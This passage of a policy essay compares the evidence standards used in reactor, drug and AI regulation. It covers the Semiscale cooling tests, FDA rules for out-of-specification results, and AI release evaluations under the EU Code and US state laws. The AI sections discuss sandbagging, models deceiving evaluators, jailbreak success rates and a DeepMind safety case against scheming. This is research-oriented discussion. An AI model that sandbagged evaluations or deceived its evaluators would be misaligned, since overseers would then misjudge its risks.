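The same doubt about the rig weakens the evidence from the failure far more than the evidence from the pass. The failure was strong evidence only because safe systems so rarely fail, and on a coin-toss rig they fail half the time. An applicant who raises this doubt about a failure has a good argument, but must then accept 1.6 instead of 2.4 for any pass from the same rig.

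Discounting only one of two conflicting test results can reverse the conclusion. A design might pass on one rig and fail on another, where each rig independently has a 50% chance of being uninformative. If the regulator discounts both results for this possibility, the combined evidence favours danger by about 1.24 to 1. If it discounts only the failure, the combined evidence favours safety by about 1.19 to 1.

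Sometimes a reviewer has grounds to think that a faulty rig would err in one direction. The correct discount is then different for a pass and a failure:

| Suspected fault, if there is an even chance of it | A pass favours safety by | A failure favours danger by |
|---|---|---|
| None (the rig is known to be sound) | 2.4 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Results are a coin toss | 1.6 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| Everything passes | 1.4 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
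| Everything fails | 2.4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

To judge whether a test rig was too harsh or too lenient, the reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the disputed result, such as a run on a specimen of known strength. Otherwise an applicant could claim after every failure that the rig was too harsh.

### Emergency cooling tests at Semiscale

In the early 1970s, American nuclear officials and their critics fought over a set of failures on a small test rig called Semiscale. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 5% of full power. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to supply more before the metal cladding around the fuel overheats. Reactor manufacturers relied on computer codes to predict whether that system would work, as did the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear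 power.

Semiscale, at the AEC's test station in Idaho, was an integral test rig for checking those codes. Its core had 120 electric heaters with a heated length of nine inches, while power plant fuel is about 12 feet long. It ran at a little over one megawatt and had a single cooling loop, while plants have up to four. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, tests between November 1970 and March 1971 unexpectedly showed that steam pressure could keep all the emergency water out of the core.

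Olson (1972), in *Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report*, describes how the engineers tried to find the cause:

| Test | What the engineers changed | What happened to the emergency water |
|---|---|---|
| 845 | Injected water into the gap between the core and the vessel wall | Steam swept it out of the break |
| 846 | Injected it into the space below the core, more slowly, with a smaller break | Some collected, then left through the break |
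| 847 | Altered the resistance to flow in the cooling loop | As in 846 |
| 848 | Shut off most of the gas that drives the water in | As in 846 |
| 849 | Shut off the gas earlier and added a bypass around a low point in the loop | As in 846 |
| 850 | Injected no emergency water, for comparison | – |

In test 848, about 159 pounds of water entered the vessel over 29 seconds. At first, steam flowing backwards through the core carried most of the water out of the break. As the steam slowed, water began to collect, but never more than about 75 pounds, which was too little to reach the bottom of the core. The collected water then blocked the steam's path to the break. Pressure built up until it pushed the water aside, then fell again. This cycle repeated about twice a second and eventually drove out essentially all the water. Across the core as a whole, the cladding was no cooler than in the test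 without emergency water.

This was a good way to investigate an unwelcome result. The engineers suspected that the driving gas was pushing the water out, so they shut the gas off. They also suspected that water trapped in the loop was causing back pressure, so they fitted the bypass. Either explanation might have let them blame a peculiarity of the rig, but Olson reported that neither explained the result.

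Olson also warned that the differences between Semiscale and a large reactor "make invalid any direct extrapolation" of the results. He offered them only for developing and evaluating methods of analysis, mainly the computer codes. The results could still be useful for that purpose, because a code that wrongly predicts the rig's behaviour may make the same error for a plant. It may not, though, since a process that dominates in a small vessel can be minor in a large one. Olson concluded that the tests could not settle whether a reactor would expel its emergency water, but that the codes might need to account for what the engineers had seen.

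Some differences made Semiscale harsher than a reactor, and others made it milder. Like any small model, it had relatively more hot metal to boil the water. But the engineers had switched off the heaters before injecting the emergency water, whereas real fuel would have kept producing heat. The break in tests 848 to 850 was also only a tenth of the pipe's cross-sectional area, while plant designers had to allow for a complete severance. Without calculating the net effect, nobody could claim that emergency cooling was more likely to fail in the rig than in a reactor.

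### How the commission responded

The AEC first tried to keep the results quiet. It withheld information about the tests even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, according to *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, a short history by the NRC, which took over the AEC's regulatory work. Electric companies wanted faster licensing, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor.

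But the regulatory staff took the tests seriously. On 29 June 1971, the AEC published interim acceptance criteria for emergency cooling systems, which set limits on what could happen to the fuel in a calculated accident, including a maximum cladding temperature of 2,300°F. In its announcement, the AEC cited the Semiscale tests as one reason for the criteria, which took effect immediately, without the usual comment period. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the criteria were more conservative than the earlier requirements.

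The AEC therefore took the failures into account in its decision. The dispute was over whether it had given them enough weight. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the criteria vague and said they relied on the same kind of calculation that had just failed. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a book chapter sympathetic to the group, adds that every reactor then operating or awaiting a licence could meet the criteria. According to the NRC history, some plants might have had to run at lower power.

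In the same month, the AEC cancelled funding for experiments on fuel rods at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The rods had begun to swell, buckle and rupture at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the limit in the interim criteria. Swollen rods can block the cooling channels, but the AEC's calculations assumed that the core would keep its shape. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, wrote that he and his colleagues were "astounded" by the decision. Cancelling the work soon after it produced unwelcome results looks bad, but it does not prove that the AEC acted because of those results.

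### The hearings and the final rule

Opponents of individual plants kept raising the cooling problem in licensing hearings, so the AEC moved the question to a single national hearing, which began in January 1972. The critics' best evidence came from the AEC's own staff and laboratories. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, two staff experts, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned in a memo four weeks before the AEC issued the criteria that nobody could define the cooling systems' performance well enough to license plants on that basis. Norman Lauben, a member of the task force behind the criteria, testified that reducing one variable by 20%, which was within measurement uncertainty, might turn an acceptable cooling system into one that could not prevent a meltdown.

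J. Curtis Haire managed nuclear safety work at Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor that ran Semiscale. He testified in April 1972 that the AEC reviewed his laboratory's reports before publication, and that Aerojet had been forced to remove almost all discussion of what the Semiscale failures meant for real cooling systems. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, accepted the word "censoring" but defended the practice, saying reports should contain facts, not speculation. Haire thought the division wanted to avoid questions from the public.

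Shaw's standard might have been reasonable if he had applied it to every result. But the AEC was publishing statements that emergency cooling systems would work in plants nobody had tested, and those statements were also inferences. Olson's report, published two months after Haire testified, may have lost some discussion in the same way, although its warning against extrapolation could equally have been Olson's own judgement.

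The commission's defenders had substantial arguments too. In *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems*, Leeper (1973) explained that engineers would verify the codes against laboratory experiments, Semiscale, a small nuclear reactor and minor disturbances in full-size plants, so that the case for them did not depend on one scale. Engineers were also studying how steam diverts emergency water, first with air and water in a clear plastic model and then with steam in a steel one. Leeper was president of Aerojet Nuclear, so he had an interest in the programme, but he proposed a sensible way to find out whether the Semiscale failure would also occur in a larger system.

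The AEC also argued that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, not a guarantee. Its reactors had several layers of protection, and it considered a major loss of coolant highly unlikely. When the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others asked it to shut down or reduce the power of 20 plants, it refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1975. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the court reasoned that if regulators had to close plants whenever they heard adverse testimony, they could not look for better standards without calling their existing ones into question. That is a good reason not to shut plants down automatically after every unfavourable result, but it does not excuse withholding the result.

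In autumn 1972, before the national hearing had finished, the AEC told local licensing boards to disregard the cooling question and go ahead with 17 new plants. Its final rule, issued on 28 December 1973, lowered the maximum cladding temperature to 2,200°F and specified more of what the calculations had to include, but kept three of the four interim criteria with changes in wording. Most manufacturers had wanted weaker criteria. Henry Kendall, the physicist who led the critics' technical work, considered the changes largely cosmetic because the AEC still lacked the experiments to show that the cooling systems would work.

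### The success at LOFT

The larger test came in December 1978 at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), a small nuclear reactor in Idaho designed to produce 55 megawatts of heat, about 50 times as much as Semiscale. When operators simulated a broken pipe, the cladding reached 516°C, far below the rule's limit of about 1,200°C, and the emergency water soon cooled it to 149°C. An NRC official called the experiment a success.

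This time the critics objected to the scale of the test. Kendall called it meaningless because LOFT's output was less than 2% of a typical plant's, according to Time magazine. His colleague Robert Pollard compared it to using a kite to prove that a moon rocket will work. Yet their group had become famous by publicising failures on a much smaller rig with no nuclear fuel.

Their position can be made consistent. Although a failure at Semiscale could show that a code was wrong, a success at LOFT could not show that every full-size plant was safe. But LOFT also checked the codes, with real fuel and at a larger scale, so its results still provided some evidence. The NRC planned about 20 more tests under different conditions rather than rely on a single success. Engineers also ran separate experiments to find out whether the temperature sensors attached to the outside of the LOFT fuel rods had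 helped to cool them. Symmetric scrutiny requires checking for errors like this, which would have made the result look too favourable.

### Whether a success at Semiscale would have counted

No document cited here records what the AEC would have done if the emergency water had reached the Semiscale core. The best clue is that engineers built the rig to validate the codes, and a validation test is pointless unless a match between prediction and result counts in the code's favour. In 1973, Leeper still expected Semiscale results to help show that the codes could predict how a plant would behave. The rig stayed in use until 1986, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests*. In 1988 the NRC began to accept more realistic calculations, after years of research on such facilities had shown that the 1973 methods overstated the danger.

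The AEC would therefore very probably have counted a success as evidence for the codes, then used the codes to license plants. It is conjecture whether it would also have presented the success as a demonstration of plant safety. Olson stated that Semiscale could not provide demonstration tests for power reactors, but he wrote this after the failures. A historian could check whether this caveat was already standard in the project's report on tests 803 to 820, published in October 1970, just before the emergency cooling tests began.

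If that reading is right, the AEC's stated test of representativeness treated successes and failures almost equally, because both would have reached the licensing decision through the codes. The evidence against the AEC is stronger on disclosure and scrutiny. The AEC hid the results, had discussion of their significance cut from reports, and stopped funding related experiments that were going badly. The NRC history concludes that the AEC acted hastily to protect public confidence and its licensing schedule, instead of taking time to evaluate the uncertainties.

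### When a drug maker may set aside a failure

Drug manufacturing comes closest to having a symmetric rule. Companies test samples of each batch in the laboratory, for instance to measure how much active ingredient a tablet contains. A result outside the permitted range is called out of specification. US regulations require the company to investigate every such result and to reject finished drugs that do not meet the standards.

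The FDA's non-binding guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) allows a company to attribute an out-of-specification result to laboratory error only if a completed investigation "clearly establishes a laboratory root cause". The company cannot rely on a plausible but unproven explanation, such as a careless analyst or an unreliable instrument.

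The supervisor discusses the procedure with the analyst, examines the raw data and checks the calculations, instruments and chemicals, without assuming a cause beforehand. The laboratory should do this before discarding the prepared samples, because it can use them to test its explanations. If it suspects a brief instrument fault, it can retest the same solution. If a tablet may not have dissolved fully, the laboratory can try to extract more of the drug.

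If the evidence of laboratory error remains unclear, the company must widen the investigation to production and sampling. Even if it rejects the batch, it must keep investigating, because the same fault may affect other batches, including some already on sale. The FDA expects laboratory errors to be fairly rare. A company that attributes most of its test failures to them has either a poor laboratory or a poor way of investigating.

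Two provisions apply to favourable results as well as unfavourable ones. When a reference sample shows that an instrument has malfunctioned, the laboratory must discard all the data from the suspect period, including passes. An analyst who spills a solution should not finish the analysis just to see the result, because the company could then keep a pass but cite the spill to discard a failure.

The rule still isn't fully symmetric, because a failure triggers an investigation and an ordinary pass does not. Suppose a company tests 900 sound batches and 100 defective ones, and laboratory errors reverse 4% of the results in each group. Then 36 sound batches fail and four defective ones pass. If the company investigates every failure without error, it correctly clears the 36 sound batches but never finds the four defective ones. Such investigations can only raise the number of passes, here from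 868 to 904.

Rechecking all 868 passes would take far more work than rechecking 132 failures, so the FDA's choice is understandable. A company could recheck a random sample of passes, and it could also re-examine every pass from an instrument or analyst that an investigation had found at fault. The second check takes little work, and engineers could easily copy it. If an applicant excuses a broken specimen because a load sensor was faulty, it should recheck every specimen that passed on the same sensor.

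### Retesting and averaging after the Barr case

The FDA's approach grew out of a lawsuit against Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), Judge Alfred Wolin accepted that a company may need to retest after a failure. But he ruled that it could not keep retesting until it got a pass, and that it needed a procedure, written in advance, for deciding when to stop. Matthews (2022) traces the FDA's first guide on the subject to the positions the agency took in the case.

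The judge was right, because a pass means less when the applicant could have kept trying. If safe systems pass a test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 40%, a pass on a single attempt favours safety by 2.4 to 1, but a pass within three attempts favours it by only 1.3 to 1. A hostile regulator or campaigner can cheat in the opposite direction by testing until something breaks. A safe system with a 5% failure rate has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs, so this approach can discredit most sound designs. Fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them protects against both practices.

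Averaging can hide failures even when the company reports every run. Suppose each test must show between 90% and 110% of the labelled dose, and three tests give 86%, 94% and 96%. The average is 92%, which looks like a pass. That average is a better estimate than any single result if the tablets are identical and only the measurements vary. But if the tablets differ, it conceals that some patients are getting too little of the drug. The judge thought averaging could be valid but criticised it for hiding variation. Reactor engineers face the same problem, because the hottest fuel rod can burst while the core's average temperature is acceptable.

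An investigation may also fail to find a cause. The company should then keep the failure in the record and weigh it with the other results, including any good retests. If the failure counts 12 to 1 against the system and each pass counts 2.4 to 1 in its favour, it takes about three passes to offset the failure.

### Whether danger signs deserve special treatment

Critics of a single standard have three good arguments that regulators should treat evidence of danger differently from evidence of safety, but each argument applies to a different part of the decision.

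| Argument | Decision threshold | Weight of the result | Admission of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a danger costs more than a false alarm | Changes it | No effect | No effect |
| Some tests are built to make systems fail | No effect | Changes it | Matters only if the test goes beyond the safety claim |
| One failure can refute a claim that many passes cannot prove | No effect | Changes it | No effect |

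Philosophers call the first problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, showing that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should require more evidence than showing that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

The threshold for approval depends on how much worse it is to approve an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. Suppose safe systems pass a test 95% of the time and unsafe ones pass 40% of the time. If wrongful approval is ten times as bad as wrongful delay, a regulator who starts with even odds needs three passes in a row. If it is 100 times as bad, the regulator needs six, or eight if there is an even chance that the rig passes and fails systems at random with equal probability. Each pass provides the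 same evidence whether the ratio is ten or 100. A regulator who gives failures double weight because approving an unsafe system is harmful, and then also demands a higher level of confidence, counts that harm twice.

Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that values enter earlier, when scientists decide what the evidence is. Her example was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides at different times counted different numbers of tumours, because some growths were borderline. Counting these as tumours risks a false alarm, while ignoring them risks missing a cancer.

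Keeping the threshold separate from admission is hardest here, because somebody has to choose a rule for borderline slides and may reasonably choose a cautious one. But they can choose it before examining the slides, and pathologists can apply it without knowing which rats received dioxin. The harm a mistake could do then influences the rule without letting anyone reclassify a slide because of the side it helps. Differences in harm also help to justify the FDA's different treatment of weak case reports about medical devices, since an investigation does much less harm than a mistaken approval.

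The second argument concerns stress tests, which engineers design to find out where a system breaks. Suppose a safe system passes a stress test half the time and an unsafe one passes 5% of the time. A failure is then only 1.9 times as likely from an unsafe system as from a safe one, while a pass is 10 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, so a regulator who gave both results equal weight would misread the test.

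A stress test can also go beyond what the applicant claims. If a wing has to carry 1.5 times its limit load and breaks at 1.7, it has met the requirement, and the break shows its margin. The applicant should state the required load before the test. If the applicant says only after a failure that the load was unrealistic, the regulator should ask whether it would have said so after a pass, and whether it has claimed credit for passes at similar loads.

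The third argument is that one genuine failure refutes the claim that a system never fails, while even a million successes do not prove it. But most safety claims are about failure rates, which are harder to refute. One failure in 3,000 tests is consistent with a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands, although it is weaker evidence for that claim than 3,000 passes would have been.

The failure also has to be genuine. In 1906, the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a prediction rests on assumptions about the apparatus as well as on the theory, so a failed prediction does not by itself show which is wrong. Anyone defending the theory can blame the apparatus, sometimes correctly, but they should have to show that it was at fault, as a drug maker must before blaming the laboratory. The engineers at Semiscale blamed the driving gas for the loss of water, but they lost the water again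 after shutting the gas off.

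## What evidence supports AI model releases today

AI developers usually don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, whereas a drug maker that sets aside a failed test has to answer to the FDA. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a general licence for a release. Developers decide for themselves, mostly under their own safety policies, which they call frameworks, though a growing number of laws require them to document and disclose certain information. China comes closer to licensing, because companies must complete a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public.

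The US Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2 December 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the shape of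 the party's AI policy is still unclear.

### Why the evidence is partial

Even a careful developer rarely tests the exact product that users will get, in the conditions in which they will use it. It pieces together results like these:

| What evaluators test | What they can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier checkpoint | What the model could do partway through training | Whether later training added abilities or changed behaviour |
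| The model without safeguards | Roughly how much harm it could assist if the safeguards failed | How often the safeguards will fail |
| A safeguard on its own, such as a filter | Whether it stops known attacks | Whether a new attack can get past the whole system |
| The nearly finished model, for a few days | Which faults outsiders can find quickly | Which faults take longer to find |
| Proxy tasks, such as multiple-choice questions on virology | Whether the model has relevant knowledge | Whether it could help someone do the real task |

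These are the AI versions of evidence from earlier models, component tests and selected conditions, and combining them requires the same care. Suppose a filter and the model's own refusals each fail to stop one attack in 100. If those failures were independent, one attack in 10,000 would get past both. But the two safeguards may share a weakness, as the two circuit breakers at Salem did. For example, the same disguised wording might get past both. If 5% of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, about one attack in 1,700 will succeed.

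### Results with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test each model both with and without its safeguards. Evaluators use the tests without safeguards to estimate what an attacker could do after stealing the model, retraining it or finding a prompt that defeats its refusals (a jailbreak), and the tests with safeguards to estimate how well the product resists the attacks they try.

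Either result can mislead on its own. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses a random half of the set. If evaluators count refusals as wrong answers, it scores 40%. A developer with a limit of 60% would record a pass, even though the model would score 80% for anyone who got around the refusals.

A low success rate against safeguards can also make a model seem safer than it is. If a dangerous request gets through 10% of the time and the model then answers correctly 70% of the time, each attempt has a 7% chance of success. Over 20 independent attempts, the attacker has a 77% chance of getting at least one correct answer. Bowen and colleagues treat the results of both safeguard and capability tests as lower bounds on the possible harm, since attackers may find better jailbreaks and evaluators may fail to bring out everything the model can do.

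Together, the results lead to four different recommendations:

| Result without safeguards | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Probably safe to release, even for anyone to download | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| Dangerous abilities found | May be safe behind the company's own interface, with protection against theft and retraining | Improve the safeguards before any release |

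Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024. They estimated each model's ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which rarely triggered refusals, and the strength of its safeguards from 39 open-ended questions that sounded more dangerous. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70% to 75% of the chemistry questions right, but o1 complied with only 10% to 15% of the dangerous requests, while GPT-4o complied with about half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower on chemistry, at 55% and 45%, and complied about as rarely as o1.

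If the highest acceptable chemistry score is 60%, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before release, o1 may be acceptable if users can reach it only through an interface, and the other two may be safe to release for download. If the limit is 80%, all four may be acceptable. A developer that sets the limit after seeing the scores can therefore choose the verdict. The figures are also rough, since a compliance rate of 10% to 15% is only four to six of 39 requests, and five of 39 is consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 27%. Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration, not as a safety assessment of the four models.

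A developer has good reason to measure a model's refusal rate even when tests suggest the model can't help anyone make a weapon, because those tests usually rely on proxy tasks. If the evidence of inability is strong, it is reasonable to object that this evidence is sufficient and that refusals hardly matter for the current release. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate still helps the developer prepare for more capable models.

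A version without safeguards also differs from the model on sale. If developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, they have to make a special "helpful-only" version for the test, and that version is itself worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme addresses misuse by people, so it may reveal little about a model that deceives its evaluators.

In a survey of practice up to early 2025, OpenAI's report on o1 came closest to the reporting the survey recommended, with results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models for weapons-related abilities but did not say how often that version still refused, and it reported no results with safeguards. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, although it let customers retrain the model on any data. DeepSeek's report on V3 contained no safety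 evaluation.

### What the EU Code asks of an evaluation

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way to meet them. A company that signs the code agrees to release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty, using criteria that the company itself sets and justifies.

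The Code sets three standards for the main evaluations. Internal validity means the result is accurate in the test setting, for instance because the sample was large enough and the model had not trained on the questions. External validity means evaluators can use the result as a proxy for behaviour outside the test. They might support this by documenting how the test differs from real use. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

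Evaluators must also try to bring out the model's full abilities at least as well as likely attackers could, and minimise the risk that the model underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, with two exceptions. One covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a model already assessed. The other applies if the company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but still cannot appoint anyone qualified. The company must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

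These rules are a strong defence against selective reporting. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", along with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk at full ability, much as Bowen and colleagues recommended. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for the release would no longer hold. The company still judges first which results are relevant, but the AI Office can ask for more random samples.

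The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. It normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but if it believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days later. The interim report must give the company's reasons for going ahead but need not include the full evaluation results. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

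### Relying on another model's assessment

The exception for similar models works much like an aircraft maker's claim that a new wing resembles one already tested. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains models called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has much less work to do for those two.

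The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The conditions can be set beside the FAA's guidance on structures:

| Point of comparison | Aircraft structure | AI model under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A structure that engineers have tested | A model that has completed the full assessment, or that was on the market before the Code's publication |
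| Design | Nearly identical concepts and materials | No known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk |
| Use | Comparable external and internal loads | No materially different way for the risk to arise |
| Measurement | Stresses close to those in the earlier tests | Scores on light benchmarks no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases |
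| Saving | Possibly no new strength test | No independent evaluation, and fewer reports to update or publish |

The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think either model is too risky. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The benchmark condition addresses a concern like the FAA's about extrapolation. A model that scores below its reference is within the range already assessed, like a wing that carries less stress than the tested one. Unlike a wing, however, a model could sandbag, which would lower its score and make it easier to qualify. A less capable model may also be worse at spotting a disguised dangerous request, so a low benchmark score is weak evidence about its safeguards. The Code includes safeguards in the comparison, but only "known" differences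 disqualify a model, so a company has less reason to look for unknown ones.

The reference model may also be a weaker basis for comparison than a tested wing. A model that was on sale before the Code's publication can qualify without a full assessment under the Code if it meets the other conditions. Small increases can accumulate from one model to the next. The FAA prevents this for aircraft by requiring a comparison with the tested structure. The European Commission requires a newer reference model to have completed the full process, but does not clearly say whether a model that used the exemptions has done so. Requiring every comparison to be with a fully evaluated model would be safer.

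### Which laws compel disclosure of bad results

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incomplete or misleading information. These powers matter most for companies that have not signed the Code, because those companies have not promised to hand over all relevant results.

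California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced models that mainly cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that no US federal statute overrides these laws.

| Law | Timing | Must a developer disclose unfavourable results? |
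|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, to the AI Office: signatories of the Code in their reports, others when the Commission asks |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Partly, in a public summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Partly, on much the same lines as California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | The audit duty alone does not require publication |

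Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. A developer that found a serious danger in a required assessment would therefore break the law if it published a summary that implied otherwise. But each developer chooses in its framework which assessments to run, and the law does not require it to publish every test, so it could leave out a poor result from an exploratory test.

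New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In Illinois, independent auditors will check compliance each year. They could discover that a company ignored a bad result, which someone reading only a summary could not. How often they discover this will depend on whether they examine the underlying test records or only check that the company followed its procedures.

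In the EU, too, the public sees much less than the regulator. The Code asks companies to publish summaries, with sensitive material removed, only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Outside researchers therefore still depend largely on what developers choose to put in their system cards.

### What system cards leave out

In 2025, after consulting governments, academics and AI companies, researchers published STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against it. They chose these cards partly because the cards were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Two analysts usually scored each evaluation independently, then all three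 researchers settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one card, and 16 were partly or fully met by at least one. No card met the other seven. Individual evaluations met fewer criteria. The best-documented one in the Opus 4 card met 11 of 23 at least partly, and the best in the Gemini card met 5 of 19. The developers could therefore improve a good deal just by copying one another.

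Some omissions changed how a result looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see that it had improved but not how dangerous its knowledge might be. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the rest. (On one test, the experts had answered a harder version.)

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had the models pick one correct answer per question. When the test's makers required them to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden a real increase in ability. OpenAI had not ignored a recommendation to use the harder format, because the test's makers published it after o3's system card came out.

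No card met the criteria for giving an example question, full details of how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons and published none of them, although it could have shown one with the sensitive parts removed. Leaving out the results that would have changed the conclusion matters most for fairness, because readers then can't tell whether the developer would have accepted a bad result.

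STREAM measures how well developers report evaluations, which is only indirectly related to how good the evaluations are. The comparison also left out red-team tests and studies of how much a model helps human users. All three cards predate the checklist, so they do not show whether developers have since adopted it.

### How much outside evaluators can see

Independent evaluators can make up for a system card that gives little evidence only if they have enough access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that access was still inconsistent and that evaluators often had days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The Code's 20 business days would be at least four times as long.

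Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | What evaluators receive | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The ability to send prompts and read outputs, with minimal information about the model | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Limited access to the model's internal workings, with substantial information | A significant increase in ability |
| AL3 | Full access to the internal workings, including the ability to retrain the model, with comprehensive information | A very large increase in ability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

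The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it in this much detail. Charnock and colleagues interpret their levels as corresponding to what the Code terms best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, and they expect the standards to change.

Better access can help evaluators correct both underestimates and overestimates of a model's danger. Evaluators who can retrain a model or inspect its internal activity may find a danger they would miss using prompts alone. With more time, they can also repeat a worrying test and discover that a flaw in the test exaggerated the danger. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the risk of leaks, since even limited technical access can reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators controlled interfaces instead of a copy of the model, along with temporary accounts and other safeguards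 that auditors use elsewhere.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for the conditions under which outsiders evaluate AI, is another attempt to set a minimum. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Matching access to the evaluation is sound, because a test of refusals needs less access than a search for hidden abilities. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the standard does not specify which kind of access each evaluation needs, so a developer and an evaluator can still disagree about what is sufficient.

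### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if its aims conflicted with those of its developers. DeepMind argued that such a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness (a usable understanding of itself and its circumstances) to cause severe harm. It also argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If both premises are right, DeepMind does not have to prove anything about the model's aims.

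DeepMind supported the first step with published arguments and its own threat analysis. It supported the second with tests on five proxy tasks for stealth and eleven for situational awareness.

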